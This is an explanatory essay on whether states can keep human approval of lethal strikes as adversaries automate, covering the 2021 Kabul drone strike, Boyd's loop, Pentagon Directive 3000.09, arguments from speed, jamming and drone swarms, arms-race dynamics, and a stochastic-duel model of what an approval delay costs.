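# Whether a state can keep human deliberation in its use of force when adversaries automate faster

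## What a deliberation requirement is and where it adds time

A deliberation requirement is a rule, or a design feature of a weapon, that makes a human consider and approve an attack before the weapon strikes. Armed forces adopt such requirements for legal and moral reasons and to catch mistakes, but the requirements add time to an attack. Since the early 1980s, some 40 militaries have fielded weapons that pick out and attack targets by themselves, Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for the subject, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Software can now recognise many more kinds of target, and cheap drones can carry it in large numbers. This has led to a dispute about states that adopt the requirement whether or not their adversaries do. One camp expects such a state to lose to an enemy whose weapons attack without waiting for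 human approval. Its critics answer that the delay matters in fewer places than people suppose, that a state can automate its defences and still require human approval for its attacks, or that rivals can agree to adopt the requirement too.

### One strike, step by step

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone struck a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike reflects poorly on human judgment, but it is a good case to examine because people made the decisions and a later investigation reconstructed them.

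The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Army's targeting manual lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

A strike cell in Qatar was responsible for finding the target. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* says the cell's job was to disrupt plots against the evacuation. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and many Afghans outside the airport. The News International's *Pentagon* reports that the drone operators and analysts were watching several streams of threat information on the day of the strike. They settled on Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

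Fixing a target means establishing where it is and that it is what the force believes it to be. In a reservation printed with NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016), Italy places "positive identification" in this step for targets that emerge during operations. In Kabul, the failure occurred at this step. The cell mistook Ahmadi for an attacker, then competently tracked his car around the city.

The next step, which the manual calls "target", is the decision whether to strike, and a deliberation requirement puts a person here. Whoever approves the strike has to be satisfied that the target on the screen is the one the analysts identified, that the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's standing orders on when it may fire) allow an attack on it, and that the likely harm to bystanders is not out of proportion to the military gain. They also have to decide whether to wait for a better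 moment. The people in the Kabul cell believed they were stopping a bomb. The Air Force inspector general found that they failed to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors, not criminal negligence* (2021).

After the missile hit the car, the military's assessment of the strike was also wrong. The next day, General Taylor told reporters that the strike had successfully hit its target (Rev, *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30*, 2021). Nineteen days after the strike, the Pentagon withdrew that account and admitted that the strike had killed only civilians (Associated Press, *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike*, PBS NewsHour, 2021). The inspector general interviewed 22 people directly involved (U.S. Department of Defense, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS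 in Afghanistan*, 2021). Having a human decide at the right step evidently does not guarantee a correct decision.

People worked at every step of that chain, but a deliberation requirement calls for a person at only one of them. An army can automate finding, fixing and tracking and still follow the rule. The approval then takes up a larger share of the total time. If the chain lasts an hour and the commander's decision takes two minutes of it, hardly anyone would complain about the decision. If software cuts everything else to one minute, the same decision takes up two thirds of the time, and the commander looks like the bottleneck.

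The decision does not always come so late. Horowitz describes a pilot who believes an enemy radar is ahead and launches a radar-seeking missile. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch or checks whether the radar is on the roof of a hospital. Here the human decides before the weapon detects its target, so the decision adds no time at the end of the chain, but it is based on older information.

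### Boyd's loop

The idea that the faster decider wins owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot who set it out in briefings from the 1970s onwards. Boyd described combat as a contest between two cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He drew on the air war over Korea, where American F-86 pilots did well against the MiG-15, which outperformed the F-86 in several respects. He attributed this partly to the F-86 giving its pilot a better view and switching more quickly between manoeuvres.

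In Boyd's loop, a pilot observes his opponent, orients himself (fits what he sees to his training, experience and expectations), decides on a move and makes it. His move changes the situation his opponent has just observed. If the opponent is slower, his reply suits a position that no longer exists, and by the time he notices this, the first pilot has moved again. The mismatch grows with each round until the slower pilot's moves no longer fit the actual situation. Soldiers call this "getting inside" an opponent's loop. A deliberation requirement lengthens the decision step, so on a simple reading of Boyd it lets a faster adversary do this to the state that adopts it.

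The simple reading leaves out that Boyd gave most weight to orientation. If a force has misread the situation, hurrying only leads it to the wrong act sooner. The Kabul cell's problem was its orientation. Boyd's loop also describes two opponents who keep reacting to each other, whereas a kill chain describes one attack on one target, which may be something that doesn't react, such as a parked truck.

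### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Discussions of autonomous weapons use Boyd's word "loop" to describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that target. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by itself unless a supervising person stops it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. If the operator is asleep, overwhelmed or cut off, an in-the-loop weapon does not fire, an on-the-loop weapon fires without effective supervision, and a fully autonomous weapon operates as it would have anyway.

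The Pentagon calls a weapon with a human in the loop "semi-autonomous" and one with a human on the loop "operator-supervised," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In official American usage, a supervised weapon still counts as autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input. This causes a fair amount of confusion when officials and campaigners argue over how many autonomous weapons exist.

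The human role depends on both what a weapon can do and how a force uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. A state that runs such drones under a deliberation requirement could presumably drop the requirement by changing settings and orders, without building anything.

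Approval of a target can also be less specific than it sounds. The Pentagon lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank in general. Just Security gives the example of a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The Pentagon's definition leaves open whether the drones may now hunt them one by one under the original approval.

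### Latency, throughput and the link

People who call human approval "too slow" may mean any of three separate burdens, and reducing one often doesn't reduce the others.

An engagement is a single encounter in which a force tries to hit a particular target or group of targets. Latency is the time that one human decision adds to an engagement. It matters when the target will escape or fire before the decision is made. Better displays, better training, and settling part of the question in advance can all shorten it. Extra staff cannot, because ten officers take as long as one to read an image.

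Throughput is the number of decisions that a group of people can make in a given time. If one officer needs 30 seconds per target and 20 targets appear together, the last approval comes ten minutes later, even though no single decision was slow. Ten officers would finish the same list in one minute. A state can therefore increase throughput by adding people, up to a point. It can also let one approval cover a whole group of targets, but then each target gets less scrutiny.

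In Ukraine, a single small piloted drone takes three to six people to hit one target, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike. CSIS concludes that only software can reduce the number of people needed. That is plausible for most of the crew, but a deliberation requirement directly calls for only the commander. Software could take over flying the drone and watching the feeds without changing that requirement.

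The remaining burden is the communications link to the person who approves. CSIS calls this link a tether and considers it the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut it. An enemy can therefore keep an approval from reaching the weapon, however quickly the commander decides, and leave a weapon that requires approval waiting indefinitely.

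This burden is lighter for approval than for steering by hand, because approval needs a connection only until a person has approved the target, while steering needs one until impact. Ukrainian crews whose drones kept losing their signal have tried fibre-optic cables several kilometres long. Some of their weapons now also have what Horowitz calls last-mile autonomy, which means that if jamming breaks the connection in the final kilometre, the drone continues to the target by itself. The drone meets a deliberation requirement if a person had already approved that target, but not if it loses the link and then picks a new target from a stored library. Identical drones could do either, and an observer on the ground could not tell which had happened.

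### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The best-known official text on this subject is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a further update. The directive does not require American forces to keep a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in the 2023 text.

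The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 U.S. government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that judgment here means human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, as the pilot with the radar-seeking missile did.

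The directive permits autonomous weapons, but it also requires a senior review of them, except for certain classes that are mostly defensive. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. A similar group of three must approve it again before it is fielded, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area that its commanders intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. This is about the closest the text comes to requiring a human decision during an attack, and it applies only when the weapon cannot stay within those limits.

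The belief comes partly from official statements about practice. A Pentagon official said in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved that April also describes current practice as human in the loop. Both statements describe what American forces do, but the directive would allow them to do otherwise. Horowitz says that separate Pentagon policy on the use of force, tied to the laws of war, keeps people involved in battlefield decisions. But the duty he has in mind is one of human responsibility and accountability, which applies to a bow and arrow as much as to a drone and falls well short of requiring a person to approve each target.

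The United States is therefore an awkward example of a state with a deliberation requirement. Its forces mostly behave as if they had one, but Directive 3000.09 does not impose it. Anyone who blames the directive for restricting US forces in this way, or relies on it to do so, has misread it.

### Two questions about survival

Whether human deliberation can survive against faster adversaries is both a military and a political question. The military question is whether a state can keep the rule and avoid defeat, and the political question is whether governments will keep it once it seems to put them at a disadvantage. The answers can differ, because a state might abandon the rule out of fear when it could have kept it without losing, or keep it faithfully and lose. Evidence that governments abandon such rules under pressure therefore does not show that the rules were losing them wars. The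 two questions do affect each other, since a government that expects defeat has a strong reason to abandon the rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have already said competitors might compel the United States to develop autonomous weapons.

Militarily, losing an engagement is different from losing a war. A delay can lose an engagement because the launcher drives off or the other side's drone arrives first. Whether such losses add up to defeat depends on how many there are, what the side loses in them and how quickly it can replace it. Some losses also tie up far more than was destroyed. When the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS, but this was still one aircraft lost in one engagement. A won engagement can be misleading too, as the Kabul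 strike was still considered a success on 30 August 2021.

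## The case that a state which waits for human approval will lose

In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it* (2026), Isaac Flanagan and David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, predicted that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". American officers and officials had been making this argument for about a decade, though not always for the same reasons. Some have in mind missiles that arrive before anyone can react, and others a jammed radio link or a swarm too large for anyone to supervise. The argument matters in practice now that the White House has ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09.

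### The argument in four premises

In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. An engagement goes to the side that completes its kill chain first.
2. Human approval adds time to the kill chain that software cannot remove.
3. At least one adversary will refuse to accept that delay.
4. A side that loses enough engagements loses the war.

If the first three are true, a state that waits for approval will lose engagements to that adversary, and if the fourth is also true, those losses will lead to defeat. The argument also assumes that the two forces are about equal in other respects. A force that finds its targets ten minutes before the enemy does can spend two of those minutes on approval and still strike first.

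The premise about finishing first applies Boyd's idea to weapons. If two missile launchers have found each other, the one that fires first may destroy the other before it can fire back, regardless of which side makes better decisions. Robert Work, who was deputy secretary of defense under Presidents Obama and Trump, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the Terminators made faster decisions, even bad ones. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, quotes him in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Work left the question open, but it would only trouble someone who suspects that the faster side can win despite making worse decisions.

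The best support for the claim that software cannot remove the delay comes from a 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication. The essay argues that AI can cut observing and orienting to almost no time, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. Having the person decide faster doesn't solve this, according to the essay, because checking the machine's work properly takes up most of the time the machine saved, and there is little point in having a person there who doesn't check it properly. A state that shortens approval to a quick click still loses time to the click and gets very little deliberation. The essay acknowledges that a quick look catches some blunders that software makes and people don't, so the click has some value.

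The premise that adversaries automate faster is easy to satisfy because it takes only one, provided the state ends up fighting that one. In *Letting Go of the Loop*, a Naval War College paper, Air Force major Heins (2018) expects the weaker side in a conflict to find the gain in speed too tempting to pass up. The United States would then have to automate as well "or risk losing the engagement". Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who both teach at West Point, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the "Stop the Killer Robot" Debate* that a ban binds only the states that join it. They add that a state that restrains itself by policy gives up technology that could decide a future war. Both texts give reasons to expect an adversary to automate, but neither shows that one has removed people from its attacks. The Chinese scholars Scharre cites were also offering a hypothesis when they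 described a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat outpaces human decisions.

The step from losing engagements to losing the whole war has the least support. Heins opens with a fight in 1893 in what is now Zimbabwe, where 300 colonial police with five machine guns held off thousands of Matabele fighters. The police lost five men and killed 2,000. He takes it as a warning about commanders who adapt too late. But the Matabele lost because the other side had far more firepower, and deciding faster would not have saved them. The fight is therefore not evidence that deciding a few seconds or minutes slower than an adversary can be ruinous.

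### Speed: the human is slower

Missile defence is the clearest case. In *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* (The National Interest, 2018), T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, describes a unit under attack from several missiles at once, some of them faster than sound. Nobody can take in the information fast enough to defend the unit, and even an operator who accepts every recommendation from the machine slows the response. Hammes says the US Navy recognised this about 30 years earlier, when it developed an autonomous mode for its Aegis air-defence system and for the close-in weapons that protect its ships.

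Hammes thinks a human on the loop, who can veto a weapon's actions but does not approve them in advance, is little better. In his view, the state would regain the speed it lost by waiting for approval, but the veto would be mostly ineffective because the supervisor cannot follow everything the weapon does in a fast engagement and will often step in too late.

In an interview excerpted in HotAir's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019), Robert Work said that no human could keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines". According to the article's forecast, missiles would fly close to the Earth at a mile per second within a decade, and a crew that detected one 20 miles away would have 20 seconds to deal with it.

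The argument from speed has a good record in one kind of engagement, stopping incoming attacks. Scharre told the Harvard International Review, in *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, that speed was a compelling reason to take a human out of the loop entirely, but he added that the examples so far were all defensive systems with a human supervising them. Proponents expect the argument to hold for other kinds of engagement too, and Hammes wrote in 2018 that technology would "soon" increase the number of engagements that forces must fight at machine speed.

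The Cipher Brief essay takes its evidence from cyber operations, on the grounds that the argument is easier to make where fewer lives are directly at stake. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. Defenders' AI tools can write a patch, but a person usually reviews it before anyone installs it.

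The trend is steep, but most of it lies in a range where human review makes little difference. A 20-minute review barely slows a defender who has a day to respond. It takes up a third of the time if the defender has an hour, and it comes far too late if the attack arrives within a minute. The figures that would settle the matter are therefore projections. They also concern patches, which a defender can usually undo if they go wrong.

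### Hyperwar

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, took the speed version furthest in "On Hyperwar", an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. In an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said that AI would shrink Boyd's loop "to nothingness", making it almost impossible in most places to keep a human in it. Commanders could still supply the intent, but machines could take over much of the fighting. He and Allen rank the change with the arrival of cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg.

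In a later account of the idea, Husain and Allen stress concurrency as well as speed. By concurrency they mean that machines will do many things at the same moment and in step with one another. People would give broad instructions, and machines would plan, act and adapt, making thousands of decisions without further approval. This is a bigger problem for a deliberation requirement than speed alone, because if a thousand actions depend on one another, a pause to approve one can hold up the rest.

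Husain also had reason to expect weaker states to automate first, since a state that cannot match American pilots has the most to gain from replacing its own with software. The United States has long been able to afford better-trained people than its enemies, but software can train in simulation at little cost and never tires. He suggested that an older fighter jet with no cockpit and good software might beat a newer one with a human pilot.

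Some versions of the thesis threaten human approval more than others. In the 2017 interview, Husain said that pulling the trigger might still require a human for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict and in peacetime. He warned that too little human control too soon would compromise safety, while too much would leave a force vulnerable to faster enemies. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) expected hyperwar to minimise human control over most decisions "eventually", and called for safer AI whose workings people can explain. At a Pentagon speaker session summarised by NSI (2021), Allen defined hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advanced technologies. By that definition, a state could fight a hyperwar and still have humans approve every attack. Only the version in which the loop shrinks to nothing rules this out, and that version is a forecast,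 which the original article portrayed through a series of vignettes, according to C4ISRNET. Husain also had a commercial interest in the forecast, since armed forces would need much more of what his company sells if it came true.

### Links: the enemy cuts the human off

Some people who make this argument emphasize jamming more than reaction times. Petraeus and Flanagan cite both speed and the cutting of links between operators and machines, which they say is already happening in eastern Ukraine. An analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advises American forces to assume that their next major enemy will use jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons to break their connections.

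In *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (Atlantic Council, 2023), Hammes describes how jamming pushes a force towards autonomy. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's drones. Ukrainian crews respond by flying lower and looking for gaps in the jamming, and Ukrainian engineers make the drones less dependent on a pilot. Hammes thinks full autonomy is the logical end of this process, because a fully autonomous drone has no radio link to jam and needs no GPS signal.

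The link version of the argument changes two premises. A weapon that needs human approval may wait forever instead of a few seconds, and the enemy does not have to be faster or to have automated anything. Even an army that requires human approval for each of its own strikes can use a jammer. This version is hard to dismiss because armies already jam each other.

Hammes moves too quickly from more autonomy to full autonomy, though, because last-mile autonomy already lets a weapon continue to an approved target if it loses its signal on the final approach. The argument from lost links is strongest when the weapon has to find its target after losing the connection, for example when it searches for mobile launchers far behind the front. The state must then choose between a weapon that picks its own target and one that returns without firing.

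### Numbers: one approver cannot manage a swarm

The remaining version of the argument is that human operators cannot direct enough drones at once. Hammes expects thousands to be in the air at the same time and says "autonomy is the only way to employ that many simultaneously". The supply of drones is unlikely to be the limit. Petraeus and Flanagan put the number assembled in Ukraine at about 3.5 million in 2025, compared with 300,000 to 400,000 a year in the United States.

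Scharre said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that people struggle to coordinate large groups. Armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions because no commander can give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers, and most team sports have between five and about a dozen players a side. He said machines could coordinate a football game with 100 players a side and 50 balls. A drone swarm coordinated this way could attack from several directions at once and rearrange itself as the enemy reacted. He contrasted this with Ukraine, where large numbers of drones fly but most have a remote pilot and hardly any cooperate.

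Defenders also have a throughput problem, because an attacker can launch a saturation attack, sending more weapons at once than they can handle one by one. Heins puts the price of a thousand small drones at around $1.5 million. In January 2018, thirteen drones carrying explosives attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and three exploded when they hit the ground. Heins reasons that if 1,300 had come and the defenders had stopped the same share, 300 would have exploded. This estimate is crude, since a defence that copes with thirteen drones may collapse under 1,300, and Heins thinks the Russian defences would almost certainly have been inadequate. This supports automating the defence against swarms, but it has no bearing on whether the attacker needs a human to approve what the swarm hits.

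On the attacking side, one approval could cover many drones. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that this is how humans lose control. They compare the approver to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt and ends up stuffing them into her hat as the belt speeds up. An officer who faces more decisions than he can make will start to bundle them, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach him. Once he approves bundles, he no longer knows what is in them. He is now a human on the loop, although everyone still describes him as in the loop. Adding approvers may not help much in a major battle, because everyone else will be overloaded too.

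The two professors illustrate this with Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". Another said there were always more targets, with 36,000 waiting. This is strong evidence that a high volume of targets can reduce human approval to a formality. But the pressure on those officers came from their own side rather than from an enemy with a faster kill chain. Their own software produced the targets, and The Cipher Brief essay, which uses the same case, attributes the haste to operational pressure to strike at a high pace. Lavender therefore doesn't show that an army which approved fewer targets would have lost.

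A swarm also makes it harder to tell which machine needs a human approver. CSIS argues that the lethal decision lies in the software that assigns targets to the drones, not in the drones. If so, a state that posts an approver beside every drone could meet its own rule on human approval while leaving the lethal decision to the software.

### How much its holders would hand over

Few of these writers want machines to decide everything. Work's remarks on delegation concern situations in which a person is too slow to act, and elsewhere he favoured teams of people and machines. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) reports a contest in which younger officers with AI came out ahead despite having less experience, and Work wanted officers to train for this kind of partnership. He also said that the side with the best algorithms would have "a decisive advantage". An army can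 have excellent algorithms and still ask a person to approve their output, so his claim does not imply that a state which waits for approval will lose.

Hammes has the most developed alternative. He rejects the label "human out of the loop" because people design the weapon, program it, place it and switch it on. He prefers "human starts the loop", where a person sets the conditions for an attack in advance and the weapon then acts within them. The simplest example is an anti-tank mine whose designers set the trigger weight so high that only a heavy vehicle can set it off. A more refined example is a smart sea mine, which compares a ship's sound, magnetism and water pressure with the signature of a particular type of target. In an essay carried by both *The National Interest* and The Cove, an Australian Army website, Hammes offers the crews of Aegis ships as a model. They work out the system's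 engagement rules before they deploy, and a ship in the crowded Persian Gulf needs different rules from one far out in the Pacific.

Hammes confines his proposal to engagements in which time is critical. Where operators have minutes or hours, as in the drone strikes of the 2010s, he calls a human in the loop the only acceptable system. Whether his proposal abandons human deliberation or moves it earlier depends on what the person has to approve. Someone who arms a sea mine may have thought carefully about a type of ship and a stretch of water, but has not considered the particular ship that sinks. A state that requires approval of each attack could not accept that. Hammes also does not think a state can solve the problem by limiting such weapons to defence. He points out that people call an anti-air missile defensive when it destroys an aircraft 100 miles away, and asks why destroying the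 same aircraft at its home airfield should be offensive.

By 2023 he was arguing that democracies have a moral duty to field autonomous weapons. He says that responsibility for an unlawful attack stays with the commander who ordered it and the operator who activated the weapon. He also rejects the objection that these weapons violate human dignity, because he cannot see how someone killed by mistake by a machine has less dignity than someone killed by mistake by a tired or angry soldier. He grants that it was right to refuse autonomous weapons during the long American campaigns against individual militants, when analysts and lawyers had days or weeks for each strike. But he finds it hard to imagine a more unethical decision than withholding them in a large war with thousands of drones, because the government would be sending its citizens to fight without the means to win.

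That last step depends on the military argument. If a state can win while people approve its attacks, its soldiers do not need autonomous weapons to win, and most of the duty to provide them disappears. For someone who doubts the premises about speed, links and numbers, the only separate moral arguments left to answer are the replies about responsibility and dignity.

Petraeus and Flanagan sound more absolute, but their main recommendation is to reorganise forces for autonomy, not to remove the human. In passages of their essay that appear in Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype*, they expect future wars to be won by forces that treat autonomy as "a command-design problem" and adopt new doctrine and organisations to match, rather than by the sides with the most drones. Hvylya's *Autonomous trinkets* quotes their complaint that the Pentagon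 buys drones without working out how to structure and command coordinated autonomous forces. On this view, a state could drop human approval and still lose if it bought autonomous weapons without reorganising its forces to use them.

The Cipher Brief essay makes the narrowest claim, and perhaps therefore the most defensible. The claim covers only "a specific class of decisions", those where the difference in speed between offence and defence has become the determining factor. The essay supports leaving decisions in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel to people. It calls for different rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and says that nobody has yet gathered the evidence to trust most autonomous systems with lethal decisions. However, its detailed example is a software patch, and it never says which lethal decisions belong in the class, so a government that accepted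 its argument would still have to work out which strikes can wait for human approval.

### The race that neither side wants

Scharre accepts much of the reasoning about speed but presents it as a danger. He starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Suppose one state automates some of its weapons to react faster. Its rival now has less time to respond to an attack, so it automates too. The first state has lost its lead and has to automate further. After several rounds, neither has gained on the other, and both have forces that fight too fast for their leaders to control.

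States can end up automating decisions to use force even if none of them wants to. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers strongly prefer to keep humans in the loop because they know the machines make mistakes. Each side might be content to keep people deciding if it could be sure that the other would, but both fear being the only one to wait. That fear can drive them to automate even if the faster side would not actually win engagements. Proof that an adversary is behind would therefore slow the race only if the other government saw the proof and believed it.

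Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed", using the term as biologists do when predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither ends up better off. His military precedent is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly because it feared French work on gas, and it increased suffering on both sides without giving either much military advantage. Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race in the usual sense. On one standard definition, military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 per cent a year, against a normal 4 to 5 per cent. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

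Financial trading firms similarly automated to beat one another by milliseconds, and markets became prone to sudden crashes that no trader intended. Regulators responded by halting trading whenever prices move too fast. Scharre notes that nobody has that authority over states at war, so states would have to impose any such limit themselves.

He says machines control the fighting today only in narrow areas, such as the close defence of ships and bases, and thinks it might take several decades for the pace of war to exceed what humans can manage. He expects strong pressure to remove people "at least in certain kinds of scenarios", but says armed forces can still choose how they use the technology. He thinks the outcome will ultimately depend on what works in battle, which armies seldom know until they fight.

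Critics of the argument reject different premises. Some say speed decides only certain kinds of engagement, so they reject the premise that the side that finishes first generally wins. Those who would automate defence but keep human approval for attack dispute the premise that delay is unavoidable, since software can replace the human in engagements that cannot wait. Advocates of mutual restraint, in which each adversary holds back on condition that the others do too, reject the premise that some adversary is bound to refuse the delay. Fear of such an adversary also drives the race Scharre describes, but the link version of the argument does not depend on it, because an enemy that keeps its own humans in the loop may still jam the links other states need to keep theirs there.

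## A worked model of what a delay costs in one engagement

The harm from a ten-second delay depends on how likely the enemy is to kill you in those ten seconds. Operations research, the mathematical study of military and industrial operations, has had a way to calculate this since the 1960s. Clinton Ancker started on it in 1955 because he was working on a problem about infantry units fighting armoured ones that was too complicated to solve directly, and he wanted a simpler case to build on. His colleagues were also comparing weapons by simulating one-against-one fights by hand with random numbers, and a formula would replace that work. Williams and Ancker published the general solution in *Stochastic Duels* (1963). A stochastic duel is a fight in which two opponents shoot at each other until one kills the other, and chance determines when each shot comes and whether it kills.

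### Both sides start together

In the basic duel, A and B begin at the same moment with unloaded weapons and unlimited ammunition. Each side has a fixed chance of killing with any one shot, and the time between shots varies at random. In the simplest version, a side is as likely to fire in the next second as in any other, however long ago it last fired. One number then describes each side:

λ = shots per second × chance of a kill per shot

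A gun that fires every two seconds on average and kills with one shot in five has a λ of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per second, or one expected kill every ten seconds. A gun that fires half as often and is twice as accurate has the same λ.

For this version, Ancker (1980), in *The One-on-One Stochastic Duel*, gives A's chance of winning as

P(A) = λA / (λA + λB)

*The Status of Developments in the Theory of Stochastic Duels* (Ancker, 1966) gives the easiest way to see why. If A and B shot at separate targets that didn't shoot back, and whoever hit first won, the odds would be the same as in the duel, because only who hits first matters in either case. At every instant, the odds that A hits before B are λA to λB. Equally deadly sides therefore win half the time each, and a side three times as deadly as its opponent wins three quarters of the time.

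### One side waits

Now suppose that A must wait d seconds for a human to approve the target, while B starts firing at once. A can only win if it survives those d seconds. In any very short slice of time, B fails to kill A with a probability of 1 minus λB times the length of the slice. Multiplying these probabilities over all the slices in d seconds gives e^(−λB·d), where e is about 2.718. If A is still alive at the end, the duel starts from scratch, because B's earlier misses make its next shot no more and no less likely to kill. So

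P(A) = e^(−λB·d) × λA / (λA + λB)

Ancker derived the same factor for a different delay, the time A's shells take to reach B, and remarked that its effect "can obviously be serious". The formula applies equally to a human decision that delays A's fire by a fixed time at the start of the engagement.

The table shows what this means for two equal sides. The numbers are illustrations, not measurements of any weapon.

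| A's delay | A's chance if each side expects a kill every 10 seconds | A's chance if each side expects a kill every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 seconds | 41% | 49.8% |
| 10 seconds | 18% | 49% |
| 1 minute | 0.1% | 45% |
| 10 minutes | Practically zero | 18% |

A ten-second approval ruins A's chances in the first duel and hardly affects them in the second. The harm from the delay depends only on the product of λB and d, so whether ten seconds is slow or fast depends on what B can do in that time.

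Real approvals don't all take the same time, and this helps A somewhat. Ancker also treats duels in which one side can fire "with impunity" for a random period. If that period averages c seconds and follows the same memoryless pattern as the shots, the factor becomes 1/(1 + λB·c). With an average delay of ten seconds in the faster duel, A's chance is 25% instead of 18%. A does better because many approvals come quickly, and the very long ones do little extra harm because A has usually lost by then.

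### The point at which better weapons stop helping

A state with a deliberation requirement might hope to make up for the delay with better weapons. This works only up to a point. However large λA becomes, λA/(λA + λB) can never exceed 1, so A's chance can never exceed e^(−λB·d), its chance of surviving the wait. That falls to one half when

d = ln 2 / λB

where ln 2 is about 0.69. If B expects a kill every ten seconds, the limit is about seven seconds. If B expects one every ten minutes, it is about seven minutes. Past the limit, no gain in A's accuracy or rate of fire restores an even chance, because A is dead more than half the time before it may use its weapons.

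How deadly A must be to make up for a delay also rises steeply as the delay nears the limit. In the faster duel, A needs to be about 1.6 times as deadly as B to make up for a two-second delay, 4.7 times for five seconds and more than ten times for six. In the slower duel, an advantage of about 3.5% makes up for a ten-second delay.

A gains more by reducing λB than by raising λA, because B's deadliness counts both during the wait and afterwards. With the ten-second delay that left A with an 18% chance, doubling λA raises that chance to about 25%. Halving λB, with armour or jamming for example, raises it to about 40% and also moves the limit from seven seconds to 14. A government that wants to keep human approval for weapons that can be shot at while they wait should therefore probably spend on protecting them before it spends on firepower.

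### When shots come at fixed intervals

A constant λ spreads the risk of being killed evenly over time, but the enemy can kill only when it fires, and this difference matters when weapons fire slowly. *The Mathematical Analysis of a Simple Duel* (Groves, 1964), written at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, analyzes duels in which each side fires at regular intervals and one side starts late.

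In his first example, both sides fire every 30 seconds. The early side kills with 30% of its shots. The late side kills with 40% but starts 15 seconds later, and wins 48.3% of the duels. A delay of 1 second or 29 seconds would give the same result, because the early side would still get exactly one shot in first. Starting together would not improve the late side's chance of survival, but both sides would die in about 21% of the duels. The delay turns those duels into wins for the early side.

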